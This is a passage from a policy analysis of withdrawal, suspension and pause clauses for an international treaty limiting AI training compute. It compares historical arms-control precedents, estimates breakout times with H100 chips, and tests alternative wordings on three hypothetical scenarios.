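Notice periods in these clauses are probably short because the clauses are meant for states that believe they are in danger, and such a state will not agree in advance to wait long. The statistics also cover only what negotiators chose, not how well it worked, so they can't show whether a longer period would have kept North Korea in the NPT.

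Using 619 environmental agreements and signatures from 2004 to 2014, Peacock and colleagues found that states were more likely to sign an agreement with a relatively long notice period, though few agreements had one. States also preferred the kinds of withdrawal clause they had signed before, a modest argument for copying familiar wording. The finding about notice periods may not carry over to AI. Peacock and colleagues point out that accepting 24 months' notice instead of 12 is a small burden on a state in an environmental treaty. Under a compute limit, a leading developer could miss a generation of models during the extra twelve months.

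### The breakout calculation

At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so *n* chips need this long to perform C operations:

T = C / (n × 4 × 10^14) seconds

The formula assumes that all the chips work on one run, that the state has already connected them, and that breakdowns cause no delay. A real project would be somewhat slower, though perhaps not by much if the state had prepared during its notice period.

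| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Total in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5 × 10^22 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 3 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 3 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 × 10^27 |

(The two years that the MIRI draft gives for sixteen chips assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and half of peak speed.)

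A model trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP would pass the limit but be weaker than many that people already use. Matching the largest training runs would be more worrying. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. OpenAI used 100,000 or more chips in its largest run. If each did the work of two and a half H100s for 90 days, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 8 × 10^26 FLOP. A state with 100,000 H100s would need about five months to match Grok 4's training compute and seven and a half to match GPT-6 Astra's.

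Better algorithms shorten these times. Take a model that needed 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP when the parties signed, which is 90 days' work for 100,000 H100s. The table shows how long the same chips would need for an equally capable model later, at the slower rate of progress used earlier and at the threefold yearly rate that the MIRI report cites:

| Years after signing | Compute needed halves every year | Compute needed falls to a third every year |
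|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 days | 30 days |
| 2 | 22 days | 10 days |
| 3 | 11 days | 3 days |
| 5 | 3 days | 9 hours |

Both columns assume that research continues at its present pace, which a treaty might slow.

If the leaving state obeys the limit until its membership ends, the other parties have the notice period plus the breakout time to respond. If it starts a training run on the day it gives notice, they have only the breakout time, less however long they take to detect the run. With 100,000 H100s and a limit of 10^24 FLOP, that is seven hours at most, whether the treaty requires three months' notice or two years'. A longer notice period therefore helps only if the state keeps complying after it has decided to leave, and such a state is the smaller worry. A longer breakout time, which depends on equipment rather than good faith, also gives the parties more time to respond to a state that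 starts a run during the notice period.

### What changes if the chips are not at hand

A notice period is still useful when the leaving state keeps its chips. It leaves time for diplomacy, and perhaps for an election. Inspectors can count the chips, check that no prohibited run is under way and keep watching until the final day, so that the other parties know what the state is starting from. Those parties can also prepare, for example by improving their defences against cyberattacks. None of this delays the state once it has left, or stops it from cheating before then.

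What it must do before it can train on a large scale depends on where the chips are:

| Position of the chips | What the leaving state must do first | Rough delay | What the others would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in its own data centres | Change the software | Hours | Perhaps nothing, without inspectors |
| Under seal on its territory | Break the seals and reconnect the chips | Days to weeks | The broken seals, if the alarms report abroad |
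| In another state | Get them back, or replace them | Weeks if the host agrees; months or years if it refuses | The request, or new purchases |
| Permanently disabled | Buy or make new ones | Months or years | Purchases or factory output |

The delay estimates are judgements, and they vary widely between countries. A state that makes its own advanced chips could replace lost chips far sooner than a state that has to import them.

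Seals mainly give other states a clearer warning. A state can cut them in an afternoon, but it can't then claim to be complying, and the others don't have to wait for an intelligence agency to work out what the software is doing. Moving or disabling chips actually delays a state that wants to resume training, which is why the MIRI draft requires a state to give up its chips on exit. Either measure should come early in the notice period or, better, before anyone gives notice. If a state keeps its surplus chips abroad from the first day of the agreement, it can't later refuse to hand them over.

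Governments would resist this because the chips do useful work. One compromise is to let each state keep the chips its civilian services need and to seal or store only the surplus. But a large economy's civilian services might easily need 100,000 H100s, and the table above shows what that many could do in 90 days.

### Enforcement, and whether it survives an exit

Finke assumes that the parties cannot switch off each other's chips, and thinks states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with those that lack it, and he is unsure that they would. A government that leaves the agreement to build advanced AI may well expect to need its trading partners less.

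| Means | Ready in late 2026? | After a party has left |
|---|---|---|
| On-site monitoring | Yes for counting chips; only partly for checking what they compute | Ends, unless another agreement continues it and the host cooperates |
| Shared hardware keys | No | Continues without the host's consent, until its engineers defeat it |
| Supply cut-offs | Yes | Continues, but affects only new chips and parts |
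| Sanctions | Yes | Continues, if enough governments agree |
| Release of the other parties | Needs only a clause | Takes effect at that point |

**On-site monitoring.** International monitoring is normal in disarmament. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book, examines a random sample of registered treaties. Intergovernmental organisations have a formal role in monitoring in 63 percent of the disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. There is also a precedent for stationing inspectors at data centres, since the US nuclear regulator has kept inspectors permanently at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could count chips and examine records from the first day, but proving what a chip has computed without exposing trade secrets needs more research.

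A treaty can require inspections to continue after a state withdraws. Huikuri reports that a state leaving the Energy Charter Treaty must keep protecting existing foreign investments for 20 years. Investors have often been able to take a state to arbitration over such promises and then pursue its property abroad. Inspectors who are refused entry have no comparable remedy. The parties could create one by requiring each state to deposit money abroad, which it would forfeit if it ended inspections early. But a deposit much smaller than the roughly $3 billion that 100,000 H100s cost is unlikely to deter a government willing to risk that much hardware.

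General international law also would not limit AI training by a state that had left the agreement, because no customary rule covers it. By contrast, a country that left the Chemical Weapons Convention would still face the customary ban on using chemical weapons, since, as Helfer points out, leaving a treaty does not free a state from customary law.

The remaining members could cut off the supply of chips to a state that leaves. The legal and administrative tools exist, since the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. A cut-off works best against a state that left with few chips. A state that kept 100,000 could go on using them for years, and the cut-off would mainly stop it from adding more and replacing those that failed. A cut-off is also little use against a state that is itself a supplier. If the United States withdrew, the remaining members could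 deny it Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines only if Taiwan and the Netherlands were willing to oppose a country they rely on for their defence.

**Sanctions.** If a state breaks the limit during its notice period, it breaches the agreement, and the other members may respond with countermeasures. If it waits and leaves lawfully, other governments may still refuse to do business with it unless a trade agreement requires them to, but its exit doesn't justify breaking their own obligations. Treaties often don't address sanctions. Koremenos (2014) observes that the NPT has no formal punishment provisions despite its severe enforcement problem, and argues that states sometimes omit useful provisions deliberately. Members of a compute agreement could promise each other in advance to impose listed sanctions on anyone who trains above the limit, inside or outside the agreement. They could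 then avoid debating sanctions in the weeks when speed mattered, though each would still have to keep its promise.

The remaining members could also free themselves from the limit in proportion to how much training the leaving state can do. By the table above, the departure of a state with 10,000 H100s would justify preparing for a run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while the departure of one with sixteen chips would justify no preparation. The others could install chips and reserve power from the day of the notice, but train above the limit only once the state left or broke it. Having prepared, they would lose little time by waiting. This needs no new technology, and it deters a state that hopes to get ahead by leaving. It does not deter a state that would be satisfied with keeping level, and it makes matters worse if the danger lies in the AI systems themselves.

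### Chips that need several keys

Shared keys are the only item on the list that could stop a training run inside a country that no longer admits inspectors. Finke traces the idea to Aarne and Petrie (2025) and Scher and Thiergart (2025). A chip would work only while it held a valid licence, which would require digital signatures from several parties. The other parties could halt a state's AI development by withholding their signatures.

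Such chips are not ready. The MIRI report estimated that controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and the chips already in data centres were not designed for such controls. After an exit, the owner would have the chips, skilled engineers and no inspectors to prevent tampering. The keys should therefore be treated as a temporary barrier. If a country needed a year to defeat them, they would provide a year of breakout time that did not depend on its good faith.

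The obvious objection to locking chips so that they need a rival's signature to run is that the rival could stop a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's fraud checks as well as a training run, because the same chips run all of them. Few governments would give an adversary that power. In a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, each side might fear that the other was about to withhold its signature, and so have a reason to break the locks first.

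The number of signatures can reduce the danger. Suppose five parties hold keys:

| Signatures needed | Who can switch chips off | Who can keep its chips running after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | Any one party | A state with the support of all four others |
| 4 | Any two together | A state with three supporters |
| 3 | Any three together | A state with two supporters |

If three signatures were enough to keep chips running, neither Washington nor Beijing could shut down the other's chips alone. But this protection against blackmail would also help violators, because a state that left the agreement could keep its chips running with the signatures of two allies. In an agreement between only two states, requiring both signatures gives each state a veto, and requiring only one makes the keys useless for enforcement, because a violator could sign for itself.

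The length of a licence is a harder choice, because longer licences are safer for hospitals but limit computation less. Chips continue to work until their last licence runs out, so a 30-day licence would let 100,000 H100s perform another 10^26 operations after the others stopped signing. To keep them under 10^24, each licence would have to expire within seven hours. A broken cable or a clerical error could then interrupt civilian services across a country within hours.

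Designers might avoid part of the problem by locking the fast connections among large groups of chips rather than the chips themselves. Training a very large model needs thousands of chips in constant communication, while many ordinary services can run on one machine or a small group of them. If the signatures stopped, a country could no longer train very large models but would keep most of its services. This answers the objection much better than a promise not to abuse the keys. However, smaller training runs would still be possible, and a sufficiently capable model that had already been trained could continue doing AI research on the machines that still worked.

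### Watching research as well as chips

The second breakout table shows why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts from that draft and examines how governments could check that others obey such restrictions. It leaves open which research to forbid.

Small experiments are nearly impossible to find. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much computation in under four days. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier eventually need more chips and become easier to notice. There are also few of these researchers, and Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable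 estimate. He guesses that a criminal ban would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls that figure speculative.

His catalogue has 28 mechanisms: eight for discovering secret projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how declared chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Governments could begin using whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work immediately. He suggests modelling rewards on those of the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. People who inform on a secret AI project might also need asylum for their families. Most ways of checking what chips are doing still need a lot of development.

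Scher does not discuss what happens to these mechanisms when a state leaves. Auditors inside companies, software that reviews research code, and access to monitored chips all need the host state's permission. Whistleblowers and intelligence services do not, and chip designers and manufacturers in the remaining member states can go on reporting suspicious orders. The members would learn less about the former member than before, just when they most wanted the information, but they could still use what they learned to decide when to release themselves from the limit.

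A state that leaves also keeps its researchers' knowledge. If it had obeyed the research ban, it would start with old methods, and its chips would be less useful than the table indicates. If it had continued the research in secret, the other states would not know which row of the table applied.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and expects it to get worse as AI systems take over research. A covert project now needs chips and rare experts, who may talk. Later it might need only chips and a copy of a capable model. He thinks this shift partly helps, because governments can watch AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than if they watched people. He also warns that governments could use many of these tools for political repression. That risk also affects exit, because a government accused of abusing its monitoring powers could cite the accusation as a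 reason to expel the inspectors.

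## Alternative wordings compared and tested on three scenarios

Governments will read a compute treaty's exit clause before deciding whether to sign, so the clause affects who joins as well as who leaves. The best-known theory of both effects comes from Laurence Helfer, an American law professor. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer counted 1,547 departures from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, and asked why a government would leave publicly if it could cheat in private with little risk of detection.

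A state that follows the exit procedure leaves lawfully, so it escapes the treaty's penalties and the other members can't respond by breaking the treaty themselves. Threatening to leave also gives a state bargaining power. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the UN's labour and cultural organisations to make them change, and later rejoined both.

### Easy exit or hard exit

Governments that are unsure how a treaty will turn out are more willing to join if it has a generous exit clause, and may accept stricter limits, because they can leave if it goes badly. Once the treaty is in force, the same clause weakens it. Members may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes burdensome, and the others put less effort into an arrangement that could collapse.

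A strict exit clause has the opposite effects. It keeps out governments that were never serious, which may be useful, but it can also keep out governments the treaty needs. If compliance later becomes more burdensome, members with no acceptable way out may break the rules. Helfer doubts that negotiators can find the exact balance, but concludes that a right to leave sometimes increases cooperation. An early review, *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (Opinio Juris, 2005), found his case convincing.

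John Setear, who studied the ozone treaties, argued that a complete ban on leaving is presumably best, because states cooperate more readily if they expect to deal with each other indefinitely. Helfer replies that this argument considers only a treaty that every important state has already joined. States may also leave despite a ban. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no exit clause, and the Soviet Union and eight allies had earlier left the World Health Organization similarly. All of them returned within a few years and agreed to describe their absence as a temporary break in participation. An absence from a compute treaty would be harder to repair, because the returning state might have trained models in the meantime.

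The more a state would lose by leaving a treaty, the more freely the treaty can allow exit. A trade agreement can allow it at any time because a state that leaves loses its low tariffs. A compute limit is more like a climate treaty, where a state that leaves still benefits from everyone else's cuts. A former member of a compute agreement would remain safer as long as the others kept to the limit.

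Negotiators can change this by attaching benefits that only members receive. Under Article I of the MIRI draft, only parties could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure. These benefits would matter to most countries, but less to the United States or China. Each mainly gains the other's restraint, which it would lose by leaving if its exit released the other from the limit. That prospect gives a government that fears a race a much stronger reason to stay than it gives one that expects to win.

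Helfer describes two further ways to protect states that join. A treaty can be written to take effect only after certain states ratify it, and to end if too few members remain. The 2003 convention on the Caspian Sea required all five coastal states to ratify, and its drafters removed the exit clause. A 1931 convention on road signs would end if fewer than five members were left. For a compute treaty, the number of chips members hold would be a better measure than the number of members, because losing the United States would matter more than losing twenty states without data centres.

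### The cases side by side

A state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving a treaty, so the table lists only further duties that survive an exit.

| Agreement | Grounds for leaving | Who judges them | Notice | Further duties after exit | Suspension | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | None needed | Nobody | Two years, ending in December 1936 at the earliest | None; exit ended the treaty for all | Most duties, in wartime | Continues |
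| London Naval Treaty, 1936 | No exit clause, but rights to exceed limits | Each party | Three months' consultation for most departures | Does not arise | Any duties, in wartime | Ends after 1942 |
| NPT, 1968 | Extraordinary events | Leaving state | Three months | None | Not mentioned | Continues |
| ABM, 1972, and INF, 1987 | Extraordinary events | Leaving state | Six months | None | Not mentioned; both sides suspended the INF Treaty | Continues |
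| CFE, 1990 | Extraordinary events | Leaving state | 150 days | None | Not mentioned; most members suspended it | Continues |
| Ottawa Convention, 1997 | Any, with a full explanation | Leaving state | Six months, or longer in wartime | None from the ban itself | Not mentioned; members rejected it in 2025 | Continues |
| New START, 2010 | Extraordinary events | Leaving state | Three months | None | Not mentioned; Russia suspended it | Ends after ten years, or fifteen if extended |
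| Iran deal, 2015 | No exit clause | Complaining participant judges non-performance | 30 days from notifying the Security Council | UN resolutions still bind | In whole or in part, after a complaint | Sanctions return after a complaint |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Extraordinary events | Leaving state | Twelve months, while giving up its chips | May face protective actions | Not mentioned | Continues |
| Finke's proposal, 2026 | Extraordinary events | Leaving state | Four months | None proposed | Not mentioned | Ends after five years |

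No treaty in the table gives an outside body the power to reject a state's reasons for leaving. The naval treaties allow suspension only in wartime, and the Iran deal allows it only after a complaint. The other treaties and the two AI proposals do not mention suspension, although leaving it out has caused four disputes since 2007.

### Wordings for a pause

The italicized wordings here and below are illustrations, not quotations from any treaty. The "Panel" in them is an imaginary body of independent experts in which neither side of a dispute has a vote.

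| Choice | Illustrative wording | Case that supports it or warns against it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | *Each party shall pause frontier AI development.* | Warning: OpenAI and Anthropic stopped different activities in 2026, and both called it a pause |
| | *The operator shall stop every process that changes the model's parameters, except safety training that inspectors approve.* | Support: the MIRI draft defines a training run in a similarly broad way |
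| | *The operator shall also leave the chips used for the run idle.* | Support: OpenAI's hold on its largest run left the chips free for other work |
| Trigger | *…if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities.* | Warning: the MIRI draft leaves a similar word undefined |
| | *…if the model completes any task listed in the annex in two of ten attempts.* | Mixed: the result is clear, but rewording a test can change it |
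| | *…if the operator cannot show within 30 minutes that a security alarm is false.* | Support: OpenAI adopted this rule in August 2026 |
| Who decides | *The Council shall order and lift pauses by consensus.* | Warning: under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block a decision |
| | *The Director may order a pause. The Panel may lift it.* | Support: no accused government can then cancel a pause on its own companies |
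| Length and default | *The pause lasts until the Council considers the run safe.* | Warning: one veto could make it permanent |
| | *The pause ends after 30 days unless the Council renews it.* | Warning: the MIRI draft's emergency thresholds lapse this way, so a veto could end them |
| | *The pause lasts 60 days and continues for another 60 unless the Panel lifts it. After that, only a two-thirds vote can extend it.* | Support: the Iran snapback also put the burden on those who wanted to block it |

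The broad definition of training is the most useful of these wordings. Scher and colleagues include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches that update a model's parameters, so a company could not escape a pause by renaming its training. The definition doesn't cover a finished model that helps staff write research code, so a treaty meant to prevent that use would need a separate sentence.

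A pause order can use a less precise trigger if the pause is short and a neutral party reviews the order. A vague trigger combined with an indefinite pause would give officials far more power than most governments would accept. Article XIII of the MIRI draft offers a milder response to uncertain test results. The agreement's technical body could test permitted models and use the results to revise the compute thresholds, without accusing a particular developer.

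### Wordings for a suspension

| Choice | Illustrative wording | Case that supports it or warns against it |
|---|---|---|
| May a party suspend? | No wording at all | Warning: governments chose their own grounds and dates under the CFE Treaty |
| | *No party may suspend this agreement under any circumstances.* | Mixed: members of the landmine ban could reject Ukraine's suspension but not reverse it |
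| | *If the Panel finds a material breach, an injured party may suspend the limit for 60 days. The Panel may renew this.* | Support: both sides suspended the INF Treaty without any independent finding |
| Which duties never lapse? | *A party may suspend any duty except the training limit.* | Warning: Russia promised to keep New START's limits, but nobody could check |
| | *A party may suspend only its payments and its attendance at meetings. Without a finding by the Panel, every other duty continues.* | Support: this keeps the limit and its inspections together |

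Negotiators who want to allow partial suspension must say so in the treaty. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Helfer cites, a right to leave or suspend a treaty normally applies to the whole treaty unless the text provides otherwise. A treaty that said only *a party may suspend this agreement* would therefore let a state suspend the limit, the inspections and the reports together.

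The law also favours the states that want to continue. According to *Treaty Denunciation and "Withdrawal" from Customary International Law*, treaties normally remain in force under Article 42 of the same convention, and a state that wants to leave must show that it has met the conditions. The same rule applies to suspension. But this burden of proof has little effect if no court or panel has the power to decide the case.

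The ban on obstructing remote monitoring should also survive any suspension, because if a state expels the inspectors, the others will depend on satellites and other remote methods. Article X of the MIRI draft, following the ABM Treaty, forbids members to interfere with each other's remote monitoring or deliberately conceal activities from it.

### Wordings for an exit

| Choice | Illustrative wording | Case that supports it or warns against it |
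|---|---|---|
| Grounds | *Any party may withdraw.* | Mixed: Japan needed no reason in 1934, so nobody disputed its right to leave |
| | *A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It shall state the events.* | Mixed: the reasons can help negotiators, but North Korea's were poor |
| | *A party may withdraw only if an outsider has trained above the limit or the Panel has found a serious breach.* | Warning: in 1963 negotiators could not agree on a list of specific grounds |
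| Notice | *Withdrawal takes effect after three months.* | Warning: North Korea claimed in 2003 that a notice from 1993 had one day left |
| | *Withdrawal takes effect after twelve months. A party that revokes or interrupts its notice must start again.* | Support: this would have defeated North Korea's argument |
| | *Withdrawal takes effect after twelve months, or when inspectors certify that the party's surplus chips are in custody, if that is later.* | Support: the MIRI draft requires removal of the chips but does not make the exit depend on it |
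| Duties after exit | *Withdrawal ends all duties under this agreement.* | Warning: the NPT lets inspections end with membership |
| | *Inspections and duties of confidentiality continue for five years.* | Support: the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after an exit |
| | *The party shall keep its domestic training limits in force for two years.* | Support: companies may obey a national law even after a treaty ends |

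The clause that lists specific grounds gives members the most certainty, but it may not stop any of them from leaving. A government that wanted to leave for some other reason would have to claim falsely that a listed ground applied, or break the treaty. The extraordinary events clause is more realistic, and a government's reasons for leaving would still matter under it. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) counts a duty to act in good faith among the limits on leaving, so the other members would have a legal basis for criticising an obvious pretext.

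The 1949 Geneva Conventions are a better precedent than the landmine ban's wartime rule for making withdrawal depend on custody of the chips. A state that gives notice of withdrawal during a conflict remains bound until peace has been concluded and everyone the conventions protect has been released and returned, so it has to finish a task as well as wait. Helfer adds that an attempt to leave without meeting a treaty's conditions has no legal effect, so the state remains a member in breach. A compute treaty should state this rule expressly, because lawyers disagreed about it after North Korea's announcement.

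The wording on domestic law would settle another uncertainty, which is whether a treaty's duties end in national law when they end in international law. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer, 2019) treats this as an open question. A separate promise to keep the national limits would at least make an early repeal a breach, though a legislature could still repeal them.

### Scenario one: an outsider trains above the limit

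Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a state outside the treaty has 50,000 H100s. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, its training run passes the limit on day 6 and reaches 3 × 10^25 FLOP on day 18. The parties discover the run on day 10. The state is not bound by the treaty, so the wordings on breach and pause orders do not apply to it. An order to pause the parties' own runs would only help the state catch up.

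A party that wants to respond could use one of several clauses:

| Wording | Earliest day the party may exceed the limit | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No clause; the party pleads changed circumstances | Disputed | Probably not, because the negotiators will have foreseen outsiders |
| Extraordinary events, four months' notice | Day 132 | Yes; an outsider's run clearly relates to the treaty |
| Extraordinary events, twelve months' notice | Day 375 | Yes, but the party may decide not to wait |
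| *After 30 days' consultation, each party may exceed the limit as far as it considers necessary.* | Day 40 | Yes, but nothing restrains the response |
| *After 30 days' consultation, the limit rises for one year to the size of the outsider's run.* | Day 40 | Yes, if the parties can agree on the size |

Arguing changed circumstances would be a poor choice even if the facts supported it better. Helfer cites a scholar's conclusion that no state had ever won a court case with this argument, and suggests that ordinary exit clauses have made it largely unnecessary.

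The escalator with a cap is the best of these for parties that mainly fear falling behind, because they can respond without leaving. They would still have to estimate the size of the run. They might be able to tell from the site's power supply that it holds about 50,000 chips, but not exactly how long the chips were used for this run. If the run took between 12 and 25 days, it used between 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the parties would disagree about whether to use the upper or lower figure.

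This addition would prevent that dispute: *the Panel shall estimate the size within 20 days, and if it gives a range, the lower figure applies*. Using the lower figure slightly favours the outsider, which may be hard to accept in a treaty between military rivals, but it also keeps the parties from raising their own limit on weak evidence.

Parties that mainly fear losing control of AI would still have to persuade the outsider to stop or join. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, an agreement between the United States and China might hold for only a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up. The MIRI draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, force, but the outsider has never agreed to either. Although the wording would be clear to members, it would still lead to the most dangerous dispute, the one with the outsider.

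### Scenario two: an accused party suspends inspections

Now suppose that one member, B, is accused of hiding 20,000 H100s in a building it describes as a weather centre. These chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 14.5 days. The accusation arrives on day 0. B acknowledges it within 36 hours and gives its explanation on day 5, as the MIRI draft requires. The accuser is not satisfied and asks for an inspection on day 6. B accuses the inspectors of spying, suspends all inspections and promises to respect the limit.

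1. **Can B suspend inspections?** If the treaty does not mention suspension, B can claim that the spying was a material breach. The others can answer that B has proved nothing. If the treaty lets B suspend everything except the limit, B is acting lawfully, and its promise is the only evidence the others have. If the treaty lets members suspend only payments and attendance, B is plainly in breach.

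2. **Who can order the inspection?** Under the MIRI draft, B could veto the inspection if it were the United States or China. A vote by the Panel would avoid this. The draft also requires both B and the accuser to approve the inspectors, which protects against spies but gives B another way to delay. The treaty could let B reject a few names from a list that everyone accepted in advance, but not the whole list.

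3. **What happens while B decides?** During the 24 hours that the MIRI draft allows B for opening the building, officials from another party may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. That should reveal an attempt to remove 20,000 chips, but not the deletion of a training record.

4. **When may the others act?** Suppose the treaty provides that *refusing an authorised inspection for 72 hours has the same consequences as exceeding the limit*. The Panel then only has to establish whether the inspectors got in. It could do this by about day 11, before chips that started on day 0 could have completed the run. Without this sentence, the others would have to prove what is inside a building they can't enter.

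5. **What may they do?** They could stop sharing data with B at once and begin preparing their own chips, but under the 60-day suspension clause they could train above the limit only after the Panel's finding. That still gives an ambitious accuser a reason to hope that B refuses.

The outcome here depends mainly on the sentence about refused inspections, so B will argue that the request was an abuse. That is a fair concern for a country whose rivals want to see its military computers. The MIRI draft limits each country to 20 such inspections a year and requires inspectors to report only what is relevant to the agreement. The treaty could also bar a member from requesting inspections for a year if the Panel considers two of its requests unfounded.

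B may then give notice of withdrawal. If it cannot leave until it places its surplus chips in custody, B formally remains a member for as long as it keeps them, but the building stays closed. With an easier exit clause, B might have left without hiding anything, and the other members would at least have known that it had left.

### Scenario three: the term ends and nobody can say that training is safe

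In the last case, thirty parties have a five-year agreement. The experts report that they cannot tell whether larger training runs would be safe. Twenty-two parties want to keep the limit, five want to end it and three are undecided. Everything now depends on the default:

| Wording | Result | Possible dispute |
|---|---|---|
| *The limit ends after five years unless all parties extend it.* | It ends | None; a single party could have caused this |
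| *After five years, the parties may agree to extend the limit or to end it.* | Unclear | Does it continue if they agree on neither? |
| *The limit continues until two thirds of the parties vote to raise or end it.* | It continues | The five may feel trapped |
| *The parties shall choose by majority between five more years and an indefinite extension.* | It continues, if a majority supports the same option | What if the 22 split? |
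| *If the parties cannot agree, the limit doubles every six months.* | It rises gradually | None about the rule, but nobody gets what they wanted |

The unclear wording resembles Finke's recommendation. He proposes that the agreement end after five years, so the limit would probably lapse if the parties deadlocked. But he also says the parties "may agree" to extend or terminate it, so a government that wanted to keep the limit could argue that ending it required a decision too. Adding a sentence that states what happens in a deadlock would remove the ambiguity.

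The choice between two extensions is based on the NPT and needs a similar fix. If twelve parties preferred five more years and ten preferred an indefinite extension, neither option would have a majority of the thirty. The treaty should say that the shorter extension then applies. Otherwise, the five governments that wanted no limit on training compute could win because their opponents disagreed about how long the limit should last.

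A limit that continues by default is the safest rule on paper, but its value depends on who the five are. If they are small states without large data centres, their departure would change little. If they include the United States or China and those states leave, the majority can keep the treaty in force, but it would lose the restraint that made it worthwhile. The treaty could address this with a clause: *the limit ends if parties that held more than a third of the declared chips have left*. The remaining members would keep their inspections and incident reports, and could negotiate a new limit. However, the clause would also give a large state more power in the vote, since it could threaten to end the limit by leaving.

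The difficulty of exit then matters as much as the default. A dissatisfied government can lose the vote and leave if it needs to give only four months' notice and can keep its chips. If it must give twelve months' notice and place its surplus chips in custody, it has more reason to stay and bargain, but also more reason to cheat. A government that expected to lose such a vote might never have signed a treaty with both a permanent default and a hard exit. Finke's fixed term and short notice would attract more signatures, but one reluctant government could wait out the limit.

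The doubling limit is a compromise between those positions. It would reach four times its original level after one year of deadlock and 64 times after three. That is too fast for anyone who thinks the next large model might be uncontrollable. But it avoids the sudden jump of ending all limits on one day, and testers could examine models before each increase. It also gives both sides a reason to keep negotiating, because supporters of the limit see it loosen every six months and opponents still have to wait to train without one.
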